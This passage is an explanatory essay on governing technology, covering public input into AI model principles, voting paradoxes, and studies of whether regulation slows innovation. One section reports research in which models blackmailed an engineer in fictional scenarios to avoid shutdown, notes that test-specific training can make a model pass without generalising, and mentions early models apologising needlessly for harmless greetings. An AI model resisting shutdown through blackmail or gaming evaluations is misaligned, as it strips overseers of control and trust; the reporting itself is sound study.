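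One answer is to anticipate effects better, which is the aim of technology assessment. Delft Design for Values, a research institute in the Netherlands, divides this work into advice for policymakers, public debate, and direct work on designs. Effects can be easier to anticipate than the dilemma suggests, because new products often resemble old ones. People confided in Joseph Weizenbaum's simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, so developers building AI companions in 2021 already had evidence that users might become attached to them.

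Some effects are very hard to foresee. Van de Poel mentions Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera. Its designers could have predicted worries about recording, but people also felt that the glasses intruded on them even when the camera wasn't recording, which called for a broader idea of privacy. Trials can also miss rare harms. If a product seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 1,000 people has only about a 1 percent chance of including even one case, although there would be about 20 among two million users.

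Collingridge argued instead that, since people will often be wrong about a technology's effects, they should choose designs that let them discover mistakes and correct them cheaply. Suppose a company can spend an extra $2 million now to keep its chat storage easy to change. Fixing a serious problem later would cost $5 million with the flexible design and $40 million with the rigid one. The flexible design is cheaper on average if the chance of such a problem is above 2 in 35, or about 6 percent. The company doesn't need to know the exact probability to see that the extra $2 million is probably worth spending. In real cases the costs are uncertain as well, and a company that expects others to bear the cost of its mistakes has little reason to pay for flexibility.

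Reversibility has two other weaknesses. Some harms, like a child's death, are permanent even if the company can change the product the next day. And a design that makes mistakes easy to correct may also make safeguards easy to remove. Character.AI could quickly remove open-ended chat for minors because doing so only required a software change, and the attorneys general feared that a new owner could restore it just as quickly. A company that wants to keep most features easy to change may need a law or contract to prevent changes to a few of them.

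### Social scientists in the laboratory

Another answer is to adjust research while it is under way. Funders decide which projects to support and regulators decide which products to allow, but in between, researchers make many small decisions about materials, methods and what to try next. Erik Fisher, a social scientist now at Arizona State University, calls the deliberate adjustment of these decisions "midstream modulation". He, Roop Mahajan and Carl Mitcham set out the idea in *Midstream Modulation of Technology* (2006), after Fisher had observed work in Mahajan's nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado.

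Besides observing researchers, Fisher met with them regularly and asked what had prompted the decisions they were making that week, what they were taking into account, what else they could do, and what might follow from each option. A researcher choosing a chemical might at first mention only cost and performance. When Fisher asked about alternatives, the conversation could turn to toxicity or waste without him lecturing on ethics.

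From 2009 he led a larger project, Socio-Technical Integration Research, to try this elsewhere. The project planned to place ten doctoral students in twenty laboratories across North America, Europe and Asia, typically for about twelve weeks in each. The teams reported that some researchers changed their experimental set-ups, safety practices or waste disposal, and that some got new research ideas from the conversations. They also reported that the visits did not delay the research.

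That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to steer a technology without halting it, but the evidence is limited, even with twenty laboratories. A laboratory took part only if its head agreed to have a social scientist ask questions for weeks, and heads who expected this to be a nuisance could refuse. Nobody assigned the visits at random, so we can't tell whether the laboratories would have worked faster, or made the same changes, without them. The people who judged the visits a success had also usually contributed to it. Mahajan ran the laboratory in the Colorado study and co-wrote the account of it, and the doctoral students documented the effects of their own visits. A better test would have an outside assessor compare similar laboratories with and without a visitor, counting experiments completed as well as changes made.

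Even if the reported changes are real, most are ones that a bench scientist has the authority to make. A chemist can switch to a safer solvent on her own, but the researchers who train a companion model may have no say in whether 13-year-olds can use it, or in whether the company measures success by the hours they spend talking to it. A social scientist who wanted to influence those decisions would have to sit with the executives who make them, and those executives may be harder to persuade than the head of a university laboratory.

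## Can the public decide which values AI models follow?

An AI company can ask members of the public how its models should behave. To do this, someone has to choose the participants, question them, turn their answers into instructions and train a model on those instructions. Each step involves decisions that can change the outcome, and so far the companies and their partners have made most of them.

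### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco, went through all of these steps. Anthropic was already training its Claude models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles. Anthropic's employees had written the list. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they drew up another list from public input and trained a model on it.

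A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. Dönmez and Falenska found that alignment papers often don't define whose values they mean, so naming a public at all was an improvement. But the sample included only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, confused participants had submitted off-topic or nonsensical statements.

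Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants had to vote on 30 before adding any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, insults, nonsense and anything they thought this kind of training could not achieve, which left 275 statements.

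The software then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. To stop the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 90 percent of the larger group and 50 percent of the smaller group agree with a statement. The larger group had almost twice as many members, so about 76 percent of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.45. A statement with 86 percent support in each group scores 0.74. Only the second statement would pass the cut-off, which was about 0.72.

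*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority that is large enough to form its own group, but it does little for small minorities scattered across both groups. Blind people who use screen readers, for example, could all oppose a statement without lowering its score much. The scoring also protects people by excluding positions that divide the groups. The two groups disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights, so the public constitution took neither side. Huang and colleagues left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model.

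The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, a grader model picked which of two possible responses fitted a principle better, and the new model learned from these choices. The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

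About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, the two models scored within half a percentage point of each other. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a stereotype test, with a particularly large difference for disability. Human raters found the models about equally helpful. They slightly preferred the company's model for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 comparisons in 100.

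The public model also answered some questions that the company's version refused. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, for example, it explained the evidence that the landing was real. But the public model's answers to opinion polls matched Americans' answers less closely than the company version's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, as the public's principles about impartiality would suggest.

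The exercise reduced measured performance only slightly, but the training was difficult. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account, says the team used small models to save computing power. Early versions were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses. The team doubted that it could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors. A city council or charity that wanted to repeat the exercise would probably have to rely on an AI company.

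### Rankings from nineteen countries

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared this document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of whom lived in the United States. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking, but did not propose rules.

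A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI interprets this as broad agreement with the document. But the company had trained the model on data about human preferences, which may explain part of the agreement. People and the model disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

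Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, sometimes drafted by a reasoning model, and OpenAI's staff decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, gives one example. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new text allows political content for a broad audience and adds that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party, which makes the rule clearer but hardly changes it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included this wording by October. A model may write a speech for a candidate, but not a letter designed to win over 32-year-old Black men.

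OpenAI did not adopt two more substantial requests. Many participants wanted more tailored political content, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale targeted manipulation. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more work on safeguards. OpenAI had a good reason to depart from the rankings on political content, because participants judged one conversation at a time, and a single persuasive letter may look harmless when ten million would not. The company could have explained this to participants and asked them again, but it did not check its final proposals with them.

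Anthropic (2026) has since run a far larger exercise, surveying nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and publishing the first results in June 2026. Job losses were the most common fear, held by 64 percent, and 48 percent put curing diseases among their top three hopes. Such a large sample can show how opinion differs between states, but people's hopes and fears don't show how they want a model to behave. Employers and governments are mostly the ones who can address fears about jobs, and making a chatbot more polite or impartial will not help much.

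### A machine that drafts agreements

People answering a survey have little chance to hear other views and reconsider their own. Citizens' assemblies provide this chance but are slow and expensive. Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine to make deliberation faster. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of the system on 5,734 people in Britain.

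In a typical session, five people privately write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many statements that the group might endorse, and another model predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and shows the group the winning statements. The participants rank those statements themselves and criticise the favourite, and the system drafts a new set.

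Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The mediators had training and a financial incentive but were not professionals. In one set of experiments, the share of groups in unanimous agreement rose from 23 to 39 percent. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not converge. But people also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the process may matter more than whether a machine writes the statements.

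The statements represented minorities reasonably well. On average, minorities made up 29 percent of a divided group, and the first statements gave their opinions 29 percent of the weight. This rose to 36 percent after the critiques. However, people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Tessler and colleagues also held a small online citizens' assembly, in which 200 people representative of the British population discussed nine questions over three one-hour sessions. On five of the questions, there was some evidence that opinion had shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, for example, rose from 39 to 51 percent. But participants heard no expert evidence, which a normal assembly would include. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine does not inform participants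 and assumes that they are already informed. A group that shares a false belief could therefore reach a well-drafted agreement based on it.

The philosophical objection is that the machine should not aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas did not want deliberation to be organised around reaching it. Aiming for consensus is also a practical problem for anyone writing principles for a model, because vague statements are the easiest to endorse. Nearly everyone can accept that an AI should be fair, but far fewer would accept any particular account of fairness. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement accurately, and that people may endorse it for that reason. Such a statement could help a legislature, but a model still has to answer the user in some way.

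Deliberation also takes time, although much less than it used to. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a public consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States, which took 20 years and produced a widely praised algorithm. The Habermas Machine needs about 15 minutes for each question. At that rate, discussing all 95 ideas in the public constitution would take each participant about 24 hours. A company or government could pay an assembly to do this, but could not expect volunteers on a website to do it.

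### When majorities contradict one another

Even after careful discussion, there may be no option that the majority wants. Suppose 100 people have to decide what a model should do when a user asks whether abortion is wrong. It could give an opinion, explain both sides, or decline to answer. The people fall into three groups.

| Group | Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
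| Frank | 40 | Opinion | Both sides | Decline |
| Balanced | 35 | Both sides | Decline | Opinion |
| Reserved | 25 | Decline | Opinion | Both sides |

The Reserved want the model to decline to discuss the subject, but if it must speak, they prefer an honest opinion to a show of neutrality. Each group's ranking makes sense on its own, but 65 people prefer an opinion to both sides, 75 prefer both sides to declining, and 60 prefer declining to an opinion. Whatever the model does, a majority would prefer a different response, a result known as a voting cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

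If the organisers hold votes on two options at a time, they can get whichever of the three results they like by choosing which pair goes first. If they start with giving an opinion against presenting both sides, giving an opinion wins and then loses to declining. If they start with presenting both sides against declining, presenting both sides wins and then loses to giving an opinion. If they start with declining against giving an opinion, declining wins and then loses to presenting both sides.

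Other voting rules avoid this problem but produce different winners here. The Schulze method, which Tessler and colleagues mention as a way to run the Habermas Machine's elections, disregards the narrowest of the three majorities, the 60 people who prefer declining to giving an opinion, so giving an opinion wins. The Borda count gives two points for each first choice and one for each second choice. Under that rule, presenting both sides wins with 110 points, ahead of giving an opinion with 105 and declining with 85. If people on Polis agreed only with their top two options, each option would have no support in one of the three groups. If the scoring then multiplied the support in all three groups, every option would get zero, and the constitution would not mention the subject.

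No cleverer rule can remove the difficulty entirely. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three modest conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
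- No single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

The Borda count breaks the condition about pairs. With all three options, "both sides" beats "opinion". But "opinion" beats "both sides" by 65 to 35 if the organisers remove "declining", although nobody has changed their mind about those two options. Whoever writes the list of options therefore has some influence on the result, even under a fair rule.

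Despite Arrow's theorem, majority votes do not produce cycles if everyone places the options along the same line and prefers those nearer to their favourite. Suppose discussion persuades the Reserved that explaining both sides is closer to declining than giving an opinion is, and they now rank it second. Explaining both sides then beats giving an opinion by 60 to 40 and beats declining by 75 to 25. Discussion can help even if people keep their favourites, because it may lead them to place the options along the same line.

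Organisers can also ask people how strongly they feel, not just how they rank the options. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, but organisers would have to compare the strength of different people's feelings, and Tessler and colleagues point out that people might exaggerate to gain influence. Alternatively, a company can avoid a single decision by offering several versions of a model. This works when the choice mainly affects the user, but not for targeted propaganda, which is aimed at other people.

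Social choice theory offers organisers several defensible rules for combining votes but no neutral way to choose between them. They can at least choose a rule and publish it before they see the votes.

### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Votes and rankings show what people choose, but not why. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Joe Edelman and colleagues argue that this leaves out too much. People may choose things they don't think are good for them, as when a teenager talks to an AI companion until three in the morning. Edelman and colleagues want AI developers to use "thick" models of value, which have enough structure to separate lasting values from passing wants and apply those values to new situations.

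Such a model might reveal agreement that a vote would miss. In the companion chatbot example, parents may vote for alerts and teenagers against them. But if parents value having someone step in when a child is in danger, and teenagers value being able to confide in someone without being punished, both may accept a trained counsellor.

In line with the weak thesis discussed earlier, Edelman and colleagues also argue that aligning models is not enough. If a company earns more when teenagers stay up talking to its chatbot, a better account of teenagers' values will not change what the company wants from the model. They therefore propose "full-stack alignment", which means aligning institutions, including markets and regulators, along with AI systems.

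The argument about institutions is persuasive, but the argument about values requires somebody to decide which of a person's choices express real values. A company could use that power to overrule its users while claiming to understand them. People should at least be able to see and correct what a system records as their values.

Better information about values would not settle every disagreement. In *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), John P. Nelson cites a survey of more than 2,000 Americans by policy scholar Barry Bozeman. Over 90 percent supported freedom of speech, gender equality and physical safety, among other things. Nelson thinks such values change more slowly than opinions about a new technology, which makes them a better basis for policy. But he points out that people who all support fairness disagree fiercely about affirmative action.

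### Democracy washing

Critics call a process "democracy washing" when it makes a company's decisions look democratic while the company keeps control. Whether the charge is fair depends mainly on who sets the agenda and whether the company is bound by the result.

Both companies kept control of the agenda. Anthropic invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", but the moderators removed a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records because they judged that it wasn't a relevant rule. Anthropic acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree with that judgement. OpenAI selected the prompts that participants saw. Neither company asked participants how it should make money, who should own it, or how fast it should build more powerful models.

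Neither company had to adopt the result. Anthropic trained its public model for research and continued to use the constitution curated by employees for Claude. It later added a principle about disability rights from the exercise when it trained Claude 3. OpenAI reviewed every proposal internally and said it was less likely to adopt changes to the rules with the highest authority.

These exercises were consultations, and the people who ran them mostly described them that way. Huang and colleagues warn that their method could distract from public input into how AI companies are run. OpenAI lists doubts about legitimacy among the limitations of its exercise, and it released its data and described proposals it had rejected. Criticism would be fair if either company cited its exercise as evidence that the public had consented to its models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* comes close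 when it says that mechanisms like collective alignment help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. That claim is too strong, because the exercise consulted a thousand people and OpenAI can decline their advice.

Binding a company to raw survey results would be unwise, as the rankings on tailored political content show. A company could instead let an outside body choose the questions, send the final wording back to participants, and promise to adopt whatever passes an agreed threshold unless it publishes its reasons for refusing by a fixed date. The company could still refuse, but people could see when it had and judge its reasons.

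Nelson argues that democratic governments are the main institutions through which societies act on their values, and he wants American states to experiment with rules for AI. A law also applies to companies that would not consult the public voluntarily. But a government may want to influence what models say about it. The OpenAI Model Spec requires a model to tell users when local law has made it leave something out, though the company could change that rule. Whoever organises public input would also have to repeat it as values change, or one year's vote would gradually come to constrain people who never took part.

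### Do agreed principles take hold in a model?

Who chose the principles matters much less if training doesn't make a model follow them. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how faithfully their public model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that researchers had not yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow any specific principle. Anthropic also used the same training prompts for both constitutions, which it later called a likely mistake. If few of the prompts involve disability, for example, the model has little opportunity to learn a principle about it.

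Later research suggests that a model's behaviour depends heavily on the form of its training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why earlier models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on examples of good behaviour reduced the rate of blackmail from 22 to 15 percent, and including ethical reasoning in the examples reduced it to 3 percent (summarised in Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*).

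Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. This worked as well as training on scenarios that resembled the test, and it used about 3 million tokens (fragments of words) instead of 85 million. Training on scenarios like the test improved the test score but not behaviour in separate audits. A company could therefore train a model to pass a test of the public's principles without making it follow them elsewhere.

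Even the examples with ethical reasoning did not eliminate blackmail. A method that generalises much better than another can still fail in untested situations.

The public constitution of 2023 was a list of instructions without reasons. If reasons help a model apply a principle in new situations, a public exercise should collect them, as OpenAI's did when it asked people to explain their rankings. But people can support the same principle for different reasons. Suppose two people vote for a rule that a model must keep users' secrets, one because she believes everyone has a right to a private life and the other because he is worried about fraud. If a worried parent asks to see a child's chats, she may object while he may not, since the parent is not a fraudster. A vote on the rule alone hides this disagreement, and somebody would have to choose between the two reasons to train a model on them.

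A fairer test of public input would be to ask the people who provided it which responses fit the principles they voted for. Researchers could give the public model and the company's version situations unlike those used in training, then show the original participants the responses without revealing which model wrote them. If participants could not tell the difference, the changes their votes made to the company's document would have had no effect they could notice on the model's responses.

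## Do safety rules slow innovation?

Unlike the public's advice, laws bind AI companies. The usual objection to binding rules is that they slow innovation. To test this, researchers have to estimate how much innovation would have happened without a rule, which nobody can observe. Countries with strict rules differ from lax ones in many other ways, and governments often pass rules after a disaster that would have changed the industry anyway. The best-known studies handle these problems with varying success, and none is about AI.

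### A threshold in French labour law

A French company takes on many new duties when it reaches 50 employees, such as setting up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen matched tax records to patents for 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms were generally more likely to hold a patent, but the share with a patent dropped among firms just below 50 employees.

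Firms that stop at 49 employees might be unusual in other ways, so the economists also looked at what happened when demand for a firm's exports grew for reasons outside its control. On average, a 10 percent larger market led to about 1.1 percent more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, which suggests that they were avoiding growth.

Patenting rises with size about 5 percent less steeply above the threshold than below it, a change the economists did not find in British or American data. To estimate the effect on the whole economy, they used a model in which the rules act like a tax τ on the profits of larger firms. The ratio of the slope above the threshold to the slope below it, 0.949, equals (1 − τ) to the power 1/(η − 1), where η describes how fast research costs rise as a firm tries to innovate more. If η is 1.5, the power is 2, so (1 − τ)² = 0.949 and the tax is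 about 2.6 percent. In the model, a tax of this size reduces French innovation by 5.7 percent and annual growth from about 1.7 to 1.6 percent.

The effect near the threshold is well supported, but the 5.7 percent estimate is much less certain. It rises to 9.2 percent if η is 1.3 and falls to 2.9 percent if η is 2. The deterrent effect appeared only for minor inventions, with no significant effect among the most-cited tenth of patents. Most of these rules concern labour relations, so they may be a poor guide to rules about dangerous products. In a summary of the study, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen add that they estimated only the rules' costs, and that the rules could still be worthwhile if society values job security highly enough.

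### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It restricts how companies use personal data, with fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen et al., 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47 percent.

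The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3 percent of usage. The new apps that were never released could matter more, because developers find it hard to predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps fell by about half, and the number that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, nearly as much as it would have if success were pure luck. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps if success is pure luck, and 17.5 percent if developers can predict it slightly.

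Janßen and colleagues' study of the GDPR has no control group, because the law applies to companies anywhere that handle the data of people in the EU. In the year after it took effect, 42 percent of apps by EU developers left the app store, as did 38 to 50 percent of apps by developers in each of six other countries, including India and Japan. The researchers conclude that the law affected developers everywhere, but the pattern would be the same if something else had caused the apps to leave.

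According to a response from the University of Oxford (2022), Google itself removed many of the apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it began removing old ones in 2018. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on one day in late March, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store had no similar drop.

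Google's purge could explain most of the exits, but not why the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store. A maturing market might account for some of that fall. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The law therefore probably deterred some developers from offering apps, but the study does not establish that it drove out a third of the market.

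### The 1962 drug amendments

Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers had taken it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had kept it off the market under existing law, although some American doctors received it for experimental use. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The new law also gave the FDA control over human trials and removed the time limit on its decisions.

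Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient nobody has sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 amendments to US drug law, he fitted an equation to the 15 years up to 1962, using prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. It predicted about 41 a year, and he attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments. He estimated that they cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on drugs.

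This method attributes the effects of anything else that changed in 1962 to the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas list several other possible explanations in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Researchers may already have made the easier discoveries. Better safety tests had become available, and companies might have paid for them even if the law hadn't required it. Thalidomide had also made doctors and companies more cautious. One economist told Congress that this alone would have reduced the number of adventurous drugs, even if the FDA had done nothing.

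Grabowski and his co-authors recommend a comparison with Britain, where most of these factors also applied but companies did not have to prove effectiveness until 1971. In a rough comparison that Peltzman had cited, the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54 percent. His equation implied that the amendments had reduced the number by 66 percent in those later years. So if the other factors affected both countries equally, the amendments caused most but not all of the decline. The British comparison may also understate their effect, since British companies often developed drugs with the American market in mind.

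### What were the missing products worth?

Peltzman concluded that the amendments had reduced the number of new drugs by keeping out good and bad ones alike, much as an arbitrary quota would have. Of 80 drugs from 1960–62 that the American Medical Association had evaluated, he classed only 8 as ineffective, even under a deliberately broad definition. Sales of poor drugs also tended to fall as doctors gained experience with them.

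Congress also required the FDA to review drugs it had approved for safety alone since 1938, as the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* explains. By 1984, the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, or 31 percent, according to Wikipedia's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation*. FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* notes that the roughly 2,225 products that passed had to work for only one of their claimed uses. These figures show that a count of products on the market in 1962 would have included many that did not work. They do not directly contradict Peltzman, because they include combinations of existing drugs, whereas he studied new ingredients.

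Peltzman's article also leaves out safety. In an article excerpted on Econlib, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that the amendments would have done little or nothing to prevent the thalidomide disaster, and that they have caused deaths by keeping good drugs from patients. The older law had kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but the drug had still reached Americans through loosely supervised testing, which the amendments brought under control.

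Innovation and welfare sometimes move in opposite directions. *Peltzman Revisited* examines a 2017 change that made it easier to sell generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing ones. More manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. The paper's model suggests that this discouraged companies from developing new drugs, but consumers gained more from competition than they lost.

Privacy is harder to value. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the missing apps would cost each user about $29 a year, and that better privacy is worth between $1 and $11. But they admit to having little confidence in the price estimate behind the $29 figure, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the law was worthwhile.

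### Why the effects differ

Some compliance costs are the same however much a company sells, so a rule meant to restrain powerful companies can protect them from smaller rivals. A developer who has to spend €50,000 on lawyers and tests will abandon an app that would have earned €30,000, while a large company can spread the cost over millions of customers. Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* found that American drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies as regulation raised its costs and risks.

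Uncertainty about what a regulation requires burdens developers and may protect nobody. In the German survey, 36 percent of developers said they didn't know enough about the regulation's details. One had removed several small apps partly because the legal position was unclear, though some of them may have been lawful.

Rules can also change what companies try to invent. In France, laws meant to protect workers encouraged some firms to develop automation. When demand grew, firms just below the laws' 50-employee threshold became more likely to patent automation, which would let them produce more without crossing it.

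A credible test can also make people more willing to buy something whose quality they can't judge. Peltzman accepted that this could in principle have increased the supply of new drugs. In the 1960s, other factors outweighed any such effect. In figures collected by Grabowski and colleagues, average early sales per new drug rose from $1.7 million in 1957–61 to $3.2 million in 1967–71, but so few new drugs appeared that their combined share of the market fell from 20 to 5.5 percent.

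### The Porter hypothesis

In 1995 Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard Business School, and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can make companies more innovative. Pollution is often wasted material, so managers who have to reduce it may find cheaper methods they had overlooked.

Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer later distinguished three versions of this idea. The weak version is that environmental rules prompt some innovation. The strong version is that this innovation saves companies more than compliance costs them, making them more competitive. The narrow version is that flexible rules, which set a target and let companies decide how to meet it, are the ones that encourage innovation.

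The weak version has better support. A 2013 review by Stefan Ambec and colleagues found fairly clear evidence for it and mixed evidence for the strong one. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded in 2017 that environmental rules stimulate research on cleaner technology, but the benefits do not seem large enough to cover the costs to companies. They also found little harm to trade, jobs or productivity. Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb's 2018 analysis of 103 studies found positive effects more often for countries or regions than for firms or industries.

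The weak version is also easy to satisfy. If the law limits soot, somebody will probably work on soot filters, perhaps after giving up another project. That work is useful if soot is a serious problem, but it doesn't show that innovation has increased overall.

### Permissionless innovation or precaution?

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that governments should generally let people try new technologies without asking permission, and step in only when someone can make a strong case that serious harm will follow. He says people adapt to many of the changes they fear, and courts, competition and social norms can deal with most problems as they arise. He also argues that if developers have to prove safety beforehand, nobody gets the experience that would show whether a product is safe. The app study supports part of his case, because a rule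 that keeps out new products will keep out some successful ones if nobody can tell in advance which will succeed.

Supporters of the precautionary principle want to act against serious threats before the evidence is conclusive. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that scientific uncertainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions of the principle require developers to prove that a technology is safe.

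This case is most persuasive when people can't correct a mistake later. Money can't undo the injuries thalidomide caused, and a bankrupt company may be unable to pay its victims. Even correctable mistakes can take a long time to fix. The FDA took about two decades to deal with most pre-1962 drugs, and some proceedings were still open after 2006.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strict precaution would rule out every option, including doing nothing, because withholding a good drug also puts lives at risk. This is a good objection to counting only the harm from new products, but someone who counts both kinds of harm can still demand more evidence when the possible damage is permanent. Thierer also accepts restrictions on technologies that threaten grave and irreversible harm, so much of the disagreement is about which technologies belong in that group and who has to prove it. A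 photo filter clearly doesn't belong there, but an AI model that could help someone make a dangerous virus might, and experience with phone apps is little help in deciding whether it does.

### Rules written for AI

No study has yet isolated the effect of the EU's AI Act on innovation. The Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire, were due to follow in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

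Companies may have changed their plans before the rules applied, and changed them again when they expected a delay. A comparison with the United States would also reflect differences in investment, energy prices and market size. Other European laws make the effect of these rules even harder to isolate. In 2024 Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after a dispute with data protection regulators, and Apple held back AI features there, citing competition law.

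A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would have to spend between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up under the Act. That is 10 to 16 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in €2 million a year, but less than 0.02 percent for one that brings in €2 billion. These figures suggest that the burden would be heavier for small companies, but they don't show how many products those companies would abandon.

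The Act's computing threshold may eventually allow a better test. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it gives developers of such models extra duties. If developers are limiting training to avoid these duties, an unusual number of models should fall just below the threshold, as French firms cluster just below 50 employees. The test would still be difficult, because few models are that large and developers may also use less computing power because their methods have improved.

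### Which rules are likely to cost most?

| Feature of the rule | Lower cost to innovation | Higher cost to innovation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs | They rise with sales or risk | They are the same for every product | Fairly good, from drug companies and app developers |
| Clarity | Developers can tell in advance whether they comply | They have to guess, or pay lawyers to | Mostly surveys |
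| Approval before sale | Only dangerous products need it, and the regulator has a deadline | Every product needs it, and there is no deadline | The 1962 amendments, though they changed several things at once |
| Method | The rule sets a target | The rule prescribes a technique | Environmental studies, with mixed results |
| Effect on trust | Buyers can't judge quality and believe the test | Buyers can already judge quality | Mostly theoretical |

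Rules that take effect at a sharp size threshold also discourage firms from growing, but phasing them in gradually as firms grow would recover only part of the innovation lost in France. In Aghion and colleagues' model, most of the loss comes from firms already above the threshold, which innovate less because they bear the cost of the rules.

Suppose a government wants evidence that sepsis models work in the hospitals that buy them. It could require developers to get approval for every update, with a fixed fee and no deadline, or it could let them release updates immediately if they report each hospital's results in a standard format and pay a fee that rises with sales. The second rule would probably slow innovation less, and improvements like those in Epic's second version would reach patients sooner. But hospitals could also start using a bad update before anyone had reported on it, so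 the rule is better suited to software that advises a clinician than to software that starts treatment by itself.

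## Have earlier technologies been made safer without being stopped?

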